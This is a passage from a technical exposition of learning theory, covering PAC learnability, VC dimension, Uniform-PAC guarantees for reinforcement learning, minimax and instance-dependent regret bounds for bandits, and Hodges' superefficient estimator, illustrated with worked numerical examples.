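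The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* replaces the count of candidates. It is the largest number d such that the rules in H can label some set of d points in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the softer of two papayas tasty and the firmer one bad. Intervals have dimension 2, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4. If d is finite, the number of ways the rules can label m points grows only like mᵈ, and a more careful version of the union bound still works. The required sample size is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a factor of ln(1/ε) in the first term. If d is infinite, the class is not PAC learnable.

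The VC dimension often, but not always, equals the number of adjustable parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a sine wave with one adjustable frequency, which has infinite VC dimension because it can oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on suitably chosen points. They also point out that a computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so the class is finite in practice. The resulting bound can be very weak. With a million parameters of 64 bits each, the formula for finite classes gives a sample size of about 890 million examples for ε = 0.05.

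Learning can be computationally infeasible even when a small sample is enough. All circuits of a given size form a finite class, so a modest sample determines an approximately correct one. But Valiant noted that if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute can't be learned in polynomial time, even though the examples contain enough information.

### No free lunch

If H contains every possible rule, the *no-free-lunch theorem* applies. For any learner and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible cases, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors but the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

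The proof uses 2m equally likely kinds of papaya and every possible way of labelling them. The learner sees at most m kinds, so at least half are unseen. For any unseen kind, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that kind's label. The learner sees the same data under both labellings, so it gives the same answer and is right for one and wrong for the other. Its error on unseen kinds, averaged over all labellings, is therefore exactly one half. This makes its overall average error at least 1/4, and for some labelling the error must be at least as large as the average. The figures 1/8 and 1/7 follow by a short calculation.

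With ten times as many kinds as examples, the average error is at least 45%, compared with 50% for a constant predictor. The best learner's advantage is thus at most 5 percentage points, all from remembering the papayas it has already tasted. Similarly, every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because each has some environment that favours it. A PAC bound can be used to distinguish learning from luck only because the restriction to H makes the labels of some cases informative about others.

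Valiant uses an urn of marbles to illustrate the benefit of a restriction. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if we know that there are only ten types, his formula shows that 2,921 draws are enough to be 99% sure that the types we have seen make up at least 99% of the urn, whatever the frequency of each type.

### Counting bad episodes

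A papaya taster can finish learning before using what it has learned. An agent in *reinforcement learning*, which learns from rewards while it acts, has no such break, and its own actions determine what data it gets. In the episodic version, the agent repeats a task of H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, write Δₖ for the shortfall in episode k, meaning the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent uses. N(ε) is the number of episodes, in an endless run, with a shortfall greater than ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if

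P(N(ε) > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ))) ≤ δ

in every environment of the given size, where F is a fixed polynomial.

In the two-armed bandit, each episode is a single pull. For ε = 0.1, "always arm 1" has infinitely many bad episodes in environment B, so no F can bound their number. A delayed learner with N greater than F also exceeds the bound there. But for ε = 0.25, the constant policy has no bad episodes, because even the wrong arm loses only 0.2 per pull. So ε must be smaller than the differences that matter, or the lucky policy will satisfy the definition.

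For any ε, the definition does not count shortfalls smaller than ε. An agent that falls short by ε/2 in every episode has N(ε) = 0, so it can remain slightly suboptimal for ever. With ε = 0.1, it would lose 50,000 in reward over a million episodes. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

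Regret bounds have a different weakness. They limit only the total loss, so an algorithm can choose the worst possible policy infinitely often as long as it does so more and more rarely. A medical algorithm could give the worst treatment to an unlimited number of patients while its average result approaches the optimum.

### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues close both gaps with a definition they call *Uniform-PAC*:

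P(there is an ε > 0 with N(ε) > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ))) ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a single run of the algorithm must now satisfy the bound for every ε at once. The earlier definition allowed a different algorithm for each ε, and even a single algorithm could fail on different runs for different ε.

If F = 1/ε², for example, the agent may have at most 100 episodes with a shortfall above 0.1, at most 10,000 above 0.01 and at most a million above 0.001. An agent whose shortfall stays at 0.05 forever breaks the bound at ε = 0.04, which allows only 625 episodes with a shortfall above ε. More generally, for each ε there must be a last episode with a shortfall above ε, so the shortfall converges to zero with probability at least 1 − δ.

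A bound on regret follows too. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes the step as an integral over accuracy levels. After T episodes, the total shortfall equals the integral over ε of the number of episodes worse than ε. That number can't exceed T, and with F = C/ε² it can't exceed C/ε² either. Hence

regret ≤ ∫ min(T, C/ε²) dε = 2√(CT).

With C = 1 and a million episodes, this is 2,000, compared with 50,000 for the agent that stopped at 0.05. An ordinary PAC bound of the same form gives a weaker regret bound, of order T^(2/3), and only if the designer chooses ε for a particular T.

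To meet the new definition, an algorithm must keep using new data forever and never be badly misled. This creates another selection problem, because the agent in effect repeats its tests after every episode and so has infinitely many chances to see a misleading sample. A simple remedy is to give the n-th test a share of δ proportional to 1/n², since these shares have a finite sum. Dann and colleagues use a tighter method in their algorithm UBEV. The margin of error for an action tried n times shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), and with high probability all the margins hold for all n. Many earlier algorithms that never stopped learning had margins that widened with the total number of episodes, so they returned to every bad action infinitely often. UBEV has at most about S²AH⁴/ε² episodes in which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal, up to logarithmic factors.

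Researchers have since extended Uniform-PAC to problems with too many states to list. These results assume that a simple formula can describe the values of states or actions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves such a bound for environments with deterministic transitions, where a linear formula with d features approximates the value of each action. For all ε at once, at most about d²H⁶/ε² episodes fall short of the best policy by more than ε plus a fixed floor. The floor depends on how inaccurate the linear formula is, so convergence to the best policy is guaranteed only if the formula is exact. Steier lists overparameterised models, which have more parameters than data, as an open problem. Existing proofs for flexible models assume *Bellman completeness*, which roughly means that the model can represent any values produced by one step of planning. Practitioners can rarely check this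 assumption.

### Late mistakes and permanent failures

Uniform-PAC limits how many bad episodes there are, but not when they happen. An agent that may have 100 episodes worse than 0.1 could have the last of them after a billion good ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put a limit on each round:

P(for all t: Δₜ ≤ F(δ, t)) ≥ 1 − δ,

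where F eventually decreases with t, at best like 1/√t. This condition implies Uniform-PAC. Liu and colleagues prove that algorithms that permanently eliminate bad arms achieve the best rate. Optimistic algorithms, which pull the arm with the highest plausible value, do not. One of them, lil'UCB, is close to optimal by the Uniform-PAC standard but in some bandits has a shortfall of order t^(−1/4) at a late round t. If we ignore constants, that is 0.1 at round 10,000, where elimination would have brought it down to 0.01.

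All these definitions still allow an algorithm to fail for ever with probability δ. When the class contains only environments A and B, explore-first satisfies them all for δ = 5%, although it commits permanently to the wrong arm in about 2.1% of runs. Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead require the expected value of N(ε) to be finite. Explore-first fails this requirement because N(ε) is infinite in about 2.1% of runs, which makes its expected value infinite. The running tally meets the requirement in both environments because it is level or on the wrong side for at most 15 rounds on average. If the expected value of N(ε) is finite for every ε, the shortfall converges to zero with probability 1.

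This seems to contradict a theorem of Dann and colleagues that no algorithm can have both an expected regret that grows more slowly than T and a finite PAC bound for small ε in every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. An algorithm that might stop trying the worse arm in one bandit might also stop trying that arm in another bandit where it is the better one, and its expected regret there would grow in proportion to T. To avoid this, the algorithm must pull the worse arm infinitely often. Sukenik and Merlis observe that the proof covers only deterministic policies. A randomised policy can keep trying the worse arm with ever smaller probability. If the gap is 0.2 and the probability has fallen to 1%, the expected shortfall is 0.002, which doesn't count as a mistake at ε = 0.01. They prove that Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is best according to the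 agent's current beliefs, has a finite expected number of mistakes for every ε.

An algorithm that knows ε in advance can keep its expected count in a given bandit growing only logarithmically as ε shrinks. Sukenik and Merlis prove that this is impossible for an algorithm that handles every ε and whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every bandit. In the two-armed example, such an algorithm's expected count is at least about 1.9/ε for some arbitrarily small values of ε.

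The basic definition applies to one bandit at a time, and "always arm 1" satisfies it in environment A with a count of zero. A bound that holds for the whole class of bandits excludes this constant policy. Thompson sampling has such a bound. With K arms, its expected count is at most of order K³/ε² in every bandit with rewards between 0 and 1.

### Four meanings of "uniform"

The word "uniform" refers to different things in these results, and each kind of uniformity excludes a different kind of failure.

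| Uniform over | A single bound covers | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | every environment or distribution in the class | a constant policy that suits only one of them |
| Candidate policies | the test scores of all candidates | a bad candidate with a lucky score |
| Accuracy levels | every ε in the same run | an agent that stops learning at ε/2 |
| Time | every round or sample size | a very bad policy at a late round |

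*Uniform convergence*, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define it, combines the first two, since one sample size has to work for all candidates and all distributions. Uniform-PAC combines the first and the third. Liu and colleagues' condition adds the fourth.

Only uniformity over environments excludes the lucky constant policy. A theorem about environment A alone could be uniform in the other three senses and still hold for the policy "always arm 1".

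## What do minimax rates demand, and what do they cost?

A bound that covers every environment in a class excludes "always arm 1" only if the limit is low enough. The limits so far have been arbitrary, such as a regret of 14 over 1,000 rounds. *Minimax regret* is the lowest limit that any policy can meet. To find it, take each policy's regret in the environment that suits it least, and then look for the policy whose worst figure is smallest. For an environment class E and T rounds,

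R*(E, T) = min over policies π of [ max over environments ν in E of R_T(π, ν) ].

Lattimore and Szepesvári describe the minimax criterion as a game in which one player proposes a policy and an opponent sees the policy and then picks the environment where it has the most regret. A policy can be minimax optimal for one class of environments or number of rounds and poor for another.

### The hardest gap

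When the class contains only environments A and B, the running tally is minimax optimal. Its regret is the same in both environments, and no policy has a lower average regret over the two. Any other policy's regret in its worse environment is at least its average, and so at least as high as the tally's. The minimax regret is therefore at most 2.5, however long the game lasts. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, prove that regret can stay bounded if the agent knows the mean of the best arm and a positive lower bound on the gap, and that knowing only the gap is not enough.

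Now suppose the agent doesn't know the gap g. One arm wins with probability (1 + g)/2 and the other with probability (1 − g)/2, and the class contains both arrangements for every g between 0 and 1. The tally works without knowing g, and the random-walk calculation that gave 2.5 for g = 0.2 gives a regret of at most 1/(2g) in general. This bound is finite for every gap but grows without limit as g approaches zero. However, each pull of the worse arm loses only g on average, and the tally pulls that arm at most half the time on average, so its regret over T rounds is also at most gT/2. The two bounds are equal at g = 1/√T, so the regret never exceeds √T/2, which is 50 for 10,000 rounds.

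| Gap | Always arm 1, when arm 2 is better | Coin toss | Running tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 5 | about 5 |

No policy can do much better than the tally at the hardest gap. After t rounds, the tally has moved an average of gt steps towards the better arm, with a standard deviation of about √t. For g = 0.01, the average movement after 10,000 rounds is only one standard deviation, so the tally favours the wrong arm about 16% of the time. Averaged over all 10,000 rounds, it favours the wrong arm about 26% of the time, and each wrong pull adds 0.01 to the regret, for a total of about 26. Every pull is in effect a guess about which arm is better, and no guess based on the same record is more accurate than following the tally. Any other policy therefore has a regret of at least about 26 in one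 of the two environments with this gap.

A limit of 50 over 10,000 rounds also excludes every delayed learner that waits more than 50 rounds, because arm 2 might always give a reward and arm 1 might never give one.

### Two environments too alike to tell apart

With K arms whose means are unrelated, a policy learns about an arm only by pulling it. Lattimore and Szepesvári consider the class in which each mean is between 0 and 1 and the rewards have normal noise with variance 1. They prove that for every policy, some environment in this class has

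regret ≥ √((K − 1)T) / 27,

provided that T is at least K − 1.

For any policy, the proof constructs two environments. In the first, arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0. Since the policy makes only T pulls, at least one of the other arms, say arm i, gets no more than T/(K − 1) of them on average. The second environment is identical except that arm i has mean 2Δ, which makes it the best arm. The policy loses at least TΔ/2 if it pulls arm 1 at most half the time in the first environment or more than half the time in the second, so it has to tell the two apart to do well in both.

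Only pulls of arm i help with this. The *relative entropy* D measures how much evidence the policy's whole record provides, on average, for the first environment over the second. Each pull of arm i adds (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ², so D is at most 2TΔ²/(K − 1). An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber then limits how reliable any policy can be:

P(too few pulls of arm 1 in the first) + P(too many in the second) ≥ ½e^(−D).

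The regrets in the two environments therefore add up to at least (TΔ/4)e^(−D). A larger Δ increases the regret from each mistake but makes mistakes easier to avoid. Choosing Δ = ½√((K − 1)/T) keeps D at or below ½, so the sum is at least 0.076√((K − 1)T). The larger of the two regrets is at least half of that, slightly more than the stated bound.

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 3.7. "Always arm 1" loses 10,000 if arm 1 has mean 0 and the other arm has mean 1. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to 37 and the constant policy's worst-case loss rises to a million.

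These lower bounds are not tight. Another proof, which Lattimore and Szepesvári leave as an exercise, raises the figure for 10,000 rounds from 3.7 to about 18. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) cites a bound of √(KT)/20 for arms that either win or lose, which comes to about 7.

In *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, Audibert and Bubeck removed an unnecessary logarithmic factor from the earlier upper bound, showing that policies can achieve the rate √(KT). Their algorithm, MOSS, scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls, and pulls the arm with the highest score. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that its regret is at most 34√(KT) plus the sum of the gaps, which is about 4,800 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. The proved lower and upper bounds on minimax regret in this case are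 18 and 4,800, so we know its growth rate much more precisely than its value.

The growth rate of worst-case regret is enough to distinguish some learners. Explore-first has a worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3)K^(1/3), whatever the trial length, because a long trial wastes rounds when the gap is large and a short one often picks the wrong arm when the gap is small. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3)K^(1/3) is about 585, while √(KT) is about 141.

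Even the best policy can have high regret in its worst environment. With 1,000 arms and 500 rounds, any policy can try at most half the arms, so in some environment its regret is about 375 or more out of a possible 500.

### The price of favouring one arm

A designer might want only part of a lucky policy's advantage. For example, a company trying out new strategies might want its regret to be especially small if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) works out how much larger the regret must then be when another strategy is best. It defines the regret against an arm as how much more the policy would have earned by always pulling that arm, and considers the worst case for each arm separately.

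With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, a policy that treats all arms alike can keep its worst-case regret against each arm at around √(9 × 10,000) = 300, ignoring constant factors. Suppose the designer wants a tenth of that, 30, against arm 1. When arm 1 is the best, trying the other nine can then add only 30 to the regret, or about 3.3 per arm. Detecting a difference of size g takes about 1/g² pulls, each adding about g to the regret, for a total of about 1/g. A limit of 3.3 per arm is therefore too small to detect differences below 0.3. If one of the nine is better than arm 1 by 0.3, the policy can miss it for the whole game and have a regret of 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000, ten times the original 300.

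In general, a worst-case regret of B against one arm forces a regret of order TK/B against some other. Lattimore's full condition is that a list of worst-case regrets B₁, …, B_K is achievable, up to constant factors, if and only if

Bᵢ ≥ the smaller of T and Σ T/Bⱼ, summed over the other arms j,

for every arm i. The constants are large. The algorithm that matches the frontier has a guarantee of 252 times the listed values, so the figures of 30 and 3,000 illustrate the rate of exchange and are not literal guarantees. The same condition implies that if the worst-case regret against one arm stays constant as T grows, the regret against every other arm must grow in proportion to T. "Always arm 1" is the extreme case, but a policy can't get most of its benefit for much less.

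Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing", because favouring one action adds much less regret against the others in the *experts* setting, where the learner sees what every action would have earned. There, a learner that gives action i a prior weight ρᵢ can have a regret of order √(T ln(1/ρᵢ)) against it. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, equal weights give a regret of about 150 against each action. If one action gets all but 1/10,000 of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the regret is about 1 against the favourite and 340 against each of the others, again ignoring constants. In a bandit, an agent that keeps pulling its favourite arm gets no evidence that it should stop. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, found a similar contrast when an opponent chooses the rewards. Even if a single arm is the best in every round,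 the worst-case regret of a bandit learner does not improve, although it can improve for a learner that sees all the rewards.

Favouring a group of environments can also greatly increase worst-case regret across the full class. *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies agents that observe an intermediate variable after each action, as a doctor might measure blood pressure before knowing whether a treatment has prevented a stroke. In a "benign" subclass of environments, this variable makes learning easier. The paper proves that a policy can achieve a worst-case regret of R₁ in the subclass and R₂ in the full class, up to logarithmic factors, if R₁ × R₂ is at least the number of actions times the number of rounds and neither R₁ nor R₂ is below the minimax rate for its class. With 100 actions, an intermediate variable with four values and 10,000 rounds, the minimax rate is 200 for the subclass and 1,000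 for the full class. A policy that achieves 200 in the subclass has to accept 5,000 in the full class.

### Long-run averages and early losses

These trade-offs apply to a fixed number of rounds, so a purely asymptotic criterion can't enforce them. Bandit theorists often require a policy to be *consistent*, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment of the class. This excludes "always arm 1", but Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a consistent policy could still pull arm 1 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds.

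More precise asymptotic results have a similar weakness. For two arms with normal noise of variance 1 and a gap of g, the best consistent policies have regret that approaches (2/g) ln T. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that such formulas are not very informative at finite times if the arms are close. For g = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 1,840, although a policy that always pulls the worse arm loses only 100. The formula exceeds that policy's loss until about 250,000 rounds.

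Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove that a policy can be optimal in the long run and still have arbitrarily large losses along the way. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is an environment in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In a *robust* MDP, the designer knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and wants the highest long-run average reward in the worst case. Wang and Si show that any policy whose average regret vanishes in every environment in the set achieves this. A delayed learner can therefore be optimal in this sense, however long its finite delay.

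Their example of poor early performance has one state and two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. There is only one environment, so there is nothing to learn. The policy mostly takes the good action, but it takes the bad one for a while before each of a series of increasingly distant checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints are at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the policy has made 10ⁿ/n bad choices by round 10ⁿ. It has then lost about 167,000 in total reward after a million rounds and about 83 billion after 10¹² rounds. The average loss per round falls from 1/6 to 1/12 and eventually to zero, so the policy is optimal by the long-run standard even though its total loss grows without limit.

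To detect such behaviour, Wang and Si define the *transient value* of a policy. Let α* be the best average reward achievable in the worst environment. The transient value compares the policy's total reward after T rounds with α*T, as T grows, and takes the worst result over the set of environments. If a regret bound guarantees regret of at most c√T in the worst environment, the total reward can't fall more than c√T below α*T. But an ordinary learner has to keep exploring, so its shortfall may continue to grow.

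Their remedy is a policy that starts with the best fixed behaviour for the worst-case environment and continuously tests whether it is in that environment, by comparing how well that environment's transition probabilities and alternative ones explain the observed moves. If the evidence against the worst case becomes strong enough, it switches to an ordinary learning algorithm. The policy runs in periods of 2, 4, 8, … rounds and restarts with the fixed behaviour at the beginning of each.

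The test has to become stricter over time, because a false alarm in a long period can lose a lot of reward. In one version, period j lasts 2ʲ rounds and has a false-alarm probability of at most 4^(−j). Period 10, for example, lasts 1,024 rounds and has a false-alarm probability of less than one in a million. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the expected loss during false alarms is at most 2ʲ × 4^(−j) = 2^(−j) in period j, which adds up to at most 1 over all periods. When the environment is not the worst case, the expected time to detect that grows only in proportion to j, while the periods double in length. Wang and Si prove that the transient value of this version is at least −(4/3)s − 1, where s measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward in the worst-case environment.

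The theorem assumes that there is a single worst-case environment, that the test can distinguish it from the others, and that the agent can always get back to the states that matter. (Without the last assumption, in some classes no policy can avoid or undo certain early mistakes, and worst-case regret is proportional to T.) The policy is in effect a lucky policy for the worst case with a test to correct it elsewhere, and its guarantee is weaker than a minimax regret bound. In the worst-case environment, the limit on the shortfall holds at every T. In any other environment, the total eventually rises above α*T by any given amount, but the time this takes depends on the environment, and no single limit on it holds for all of them.

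### Is the worst case a fair standard?

The main objection to minimax regret is that the hardest environment sets the standard, so a policy gets no credit for doing better in easy ones. Over 10,000 rounds, the tally meets the limit of 50 and loses only 2.5 when the gap is 0.2, but a policy that lost 50 at every gap would meet the limit equally well. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that in classical statistics, minimising the worst case often gives a similar error everywhere, whereas in practice we usually want low regret on easy problems and can accept more on hard ones. They add that the exact minimax policy is usually infeasible to compute, and that it is not clear we should try to find it.

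MOSS shows how much regret this can add. Suppose there are 100 arms and a million rounds, the second-best arm is worse than the best by 0.01, and the other 98 are worse by 1. A policy can quickly discard those 98 and spend the remaining rounds comparing the best two. But MOSS sets its bonus as if any of the 100 arms might be the best, and an arm gets no bonus after T/K = 10,000 pulls. By then, the difference between the averages of the best two arms has a standard error of about 0.014, which is more than the gap, so MOSS may settle on the wrong one. Its regret is of order K² = 10,000, compared with K ln K ≈ 460 for UCB, an older algorithm with a larger bonus. MOSS nevertheless has the better minimax rate. This particular failure is avoidable, and some later algorithms combine the minimax rate with much lower regret in easy environments.

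The hardest environment also changes with the horizon. In the class with an unknown gap, the hardest environment has a gap of about 0.01 for 10,000 rounds and about 0.001 for a million. Regret doesn't follow the √T curve forever in any single environment, so the curve poorly predicts how a learner will improve in one. Bousquet and colleagues make the same complaint about uniform rates for learning from examples.

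The best argument for minimax regret is that it doesn't require a prior. If regret is at most 50 in every environment, its average is at most 50 under any set of weights, so people who disagree about which environments are likely can all rely on the same bound. A policy that is best under one prior may do very badly in an environment that has little weight under that prior. Someone who has no good reason to choose particular weights, or who expects an opponent to choose the environment, therefore has a strong reason to accept some unnecessary loss in easy cases.

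The designer still has to choose the class, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of a prior. If the class contains only environments A and B, the limit is 2.5 for any number of rounds. If it contains environments with every possible gap, the limit has to grow like √T, even if the true gap is 0.2.

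## Can a guarantee reward easy environments without rewarding luck?

Under minimax regret, a policy gets no credit for doing well in easy environments, while judging each environment separately sets a standard that only a lucky policy can meet. The usual fix is to compare a policy in a single environment only with rivals that also do acceptably in other environments. "Always arm 1" has high regret in environment B, so it is not used as a standard for environment A. The difficulty is deciding which other environments matter and how well a rival must do in them.

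### The Lai–Robbins theorem

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out the lowest regret that a *consistent* policy can have in a given bandit. A policy is consistent if its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment, which allows regret proportional to ln T but not √T.

Suppose the class contains every two-armed bandit whose arms win with fixed probabilities between 0 and 1. Write p* for the winning probability of the better arm, p for that of the worse arm and g for the gap between them. In the form that Kaufmann and Garivier give, the theorem implies that for large T every consistent policy has

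regret ≥ about (g / d(p, p*)) × ln T,

where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the relative entropy for a single pull, when the true winning probability is p and the alternative is q.

For arms that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, d(0.4, 0.6) = 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081. The regret is therefore at least about 2.5 ln T. The formula gives 23 for 10,000 rounds and 34 for a million.

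The proof compares environment A with a modified version, A′. In A, arm 2 wins with probability 0.4, and a consistent policy rarely pulls it. In A′, arm 1 is unchanged but arm 2 wins with probability just above 0.6. This makes arm 2 the better arm, so a consistent policy must pull it almost all the time. The policy therefore has to behave differently in A and A′, but only pulls of arm 2 can distinguish the two.

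After n pulls, the probability that an arm with a 0.6 chance of winning still looks like one with a 0.4 chance is roughly e^(−0.081n). A policy that stopped pulling arm 2 at that point would have an expected regret in A′ of order T × e^(−0.081n). For this to stay below every power of T, n must be about ln T / 0.081, or 12.3 ln T. Each of these pulls adds 0.2 to the regret in environment A, for a total of about 2.5 ln T.

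The running tally keeps its regret below 2.5 forever when A and B are the only environments. This does not contradict the theorem, because that class does not contain A′. Pulls of arm 1 are enough to tell A from B, and they add no regret in A. In the wider class, the tally is not consistent. If the arms win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, it counts each win on arm 1 as evidence that arm 1 is better, and in about 32% of runs it settles on that arm permanently, after which its regret grows by 0.1 per round.

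### What consistency excludes, and what it allows

"Always arm 1" has a regret of 0.2T in environment B, so it is not consistent. Neither is the policy that tries each arm 50 times and then commits, because its regret grows like 0.004T. The proof shows that a fixed number of tries is not enough, because the number has to grow with ln T.

A designer who knows T could use a longer trial, but this does not fully solve the problem. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that a trial followed by a permanent choice is always suboptimal. This remains true if the data determine when the trial ends, and even if the policy knows the gap.

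Neither consistency nor the Lai–Robbins bound excludes the delayed learner. If a policy achieves regret of 2.5 ln T, a delay adds only a fixed amount to its regret in environment B, so the limit of its regret divided by ln T does not change. With a delay of a million rounds, the logarithmic term does not reach that fixed amount until T is about 10^35,000.

*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) uses a condition that applies from the first round. A policy is "smarter than the uniform strategy" if, in every environment and for every T, it pulls the best arm at least T/K times on average in the first T rounds, where K is the number of arms. The paper explains that a restriction of this kind is necessary to rule out policies like "always pull arm 1". The delayed learner fails this condition in the first round of environment B. The coin toss passes, so a standard for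 learners needs both this condition and consistency.

The condition also leads to lower bounds for the early rounds, when ln T describes regret poorly. If the arms win with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, every policy that meets the condition pulls the worse arm at least a quarter of the time, on average, during the first 625 rounds or so. Regret thus grows almost in proportion to T at first and logarithmically only much later. In one of Garivier and colleagues' simulations, with six arms that win between 0.5% and 5% of the time, regret does not approach the asymptotic formula unless T is extremely large.

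A better way to exclude delays is to prove an upper bound with explicit constants. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, do this for normally distributed rewards. Their policy scores the arms in the same way as MOSS, but with a different bonus. With two arms, a variance of 1 and more than about 100 rounds,

regret ≤ (2 ln T + 4)/g + g.

For 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 112 if the gap is 0.2 and 23 if the gap is 1. A learner that spends its first 24 rounds on arm 1 exceeds the limit of 23 whenever arm 2 is better by 1.

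Because this limit differs between environments, it rewards easy ones. It still excludes luck, since the formula is fixed in advance for the whole class. The leading term, 2 ln T/g, matches the Lai–Robbins bound, so no consistent policy can improve on it for large T. The formula allows too much regret when g is tiny, but Ren and Zhang list several newer policies that achieve both the best asymptotic regret and the minimax rate.

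Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2013), in *Lower Bounds and Selectivity of Weak-Consistent Policies in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, prove that no adaptive policy can always select the better of two algorithms for the environment it is in. They also extend the Lai–Robbins bound to weaker forms of consistency. The proof above suggests how weakening consistency changes the bound. If a policy may have regret of order √T in A′, it can accept an error probability of about 1/√T there instead of 1/T, which halves the number of pulls of arm 2 it needs in A. Allowing more regret in other environments therefore lowers the standard that a learner has to match in a given one.

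### The time needed to learn how to explore

In larger problems, trying one action can give information about others, so it matters which actions the agent uses to explore. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, describe the general form of the Lai–Robbins bound. Suppose someone knows the environment and wants to collect a standard amount of evidence against every environment in the class that has a different best decision. The *Graves–Lai coefficient* is the least regret they can incur in doing so. For large T, the lowest regret of any consistent algorithm is this coefficient times ln T.

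In environment A, the coefficient is about 2.5 if the arms can have any winning probabilities. It is 0 if B is the only alternative, because pulls of arm 1 provide all the evidence needed to tell A from B without adding regret. A coefficient of 0 is consistent with the tally's bounded regret.

A learner does not know the environment, so it also has to learn which exploration plan is best. Regret bounds for earlier algorithms include a term for this that grows with the number of possible policies, which is A^(HS) for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Wagenmaker and Foster point out that the ln T term does not exceed this term until T is at least about exp(exp(S)). With five states, that is roughly 10^64 rounds.

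The paper's algorithm, AE², reduces this overhead to a polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper also defines an *Allocation-Estimation Coefficient*, which measures how hard it is to learn a good exploration plan, and proves that, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can learn an optimal plan in finite time unless this coefficient is finite. An asymptotic guarantee that rewards easy environments can therefore be true but irrelevant to any actual run.

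### Hodges' estimator

Statisticians met the same problem in the 1950s. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean θ from n measurements with variance 1. Their average has an expected squared error of 1/n, and for a time it seemed that no reasonable estimator could do better for large n. Joseph Hodges found one that does, which reports zero when the average is within n^(−1/4) of zero and reports the average otherwise.

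With 10,000 measurements, the cut-off is 0.1 and the standard error of the average is 0.01. The expected squared errors are roughly as follows.

| True mean | Average | Hodges' estimator | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

Hodges' estimator is nearly perfect when the mean is 0 and as good as the average when the mean is 0.5. But when the mean is 0.05, its error is 25 times that of the average. More data makes this ratio worse. With 100 million measurements, the error at a mean of 0.005 is 2,500 times that of the average.

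For any fixed mean other than zero, the cut-off eventually becomes so small that the estimator matches the average. If we fix each mean and then let n grow, we therefore see an improvement at zero and no loss anywhere. But at every n the estimator does worse than the average for some means near zero, and these means move closer to zero as n increases. The same order of quantifiers helps the delayed learner, because each environment has its own waiting time.

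Hodges' trick works very generally. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) explains how to modify an estimator so that its asymptotic variance falls at certain parameter values and rises at none, a property called *superefficiency*.

The hidden loss affects practical methods too. Many regression methods set small coefficients to exactly zero to discard irrelevant variables. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007) proves that if such a method finds the true zeros with probability approaching 1 as the sample size n grows, its worst-case squared error, multiplied by n, grows without limit. When a true coefficient is only a few standard errors from zero, the data look so much like data from a zero coefficient that the method still sets it to zero. These large errors occur close to the sparse cases where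 one might expect the method to help most.

### The worst case nearby

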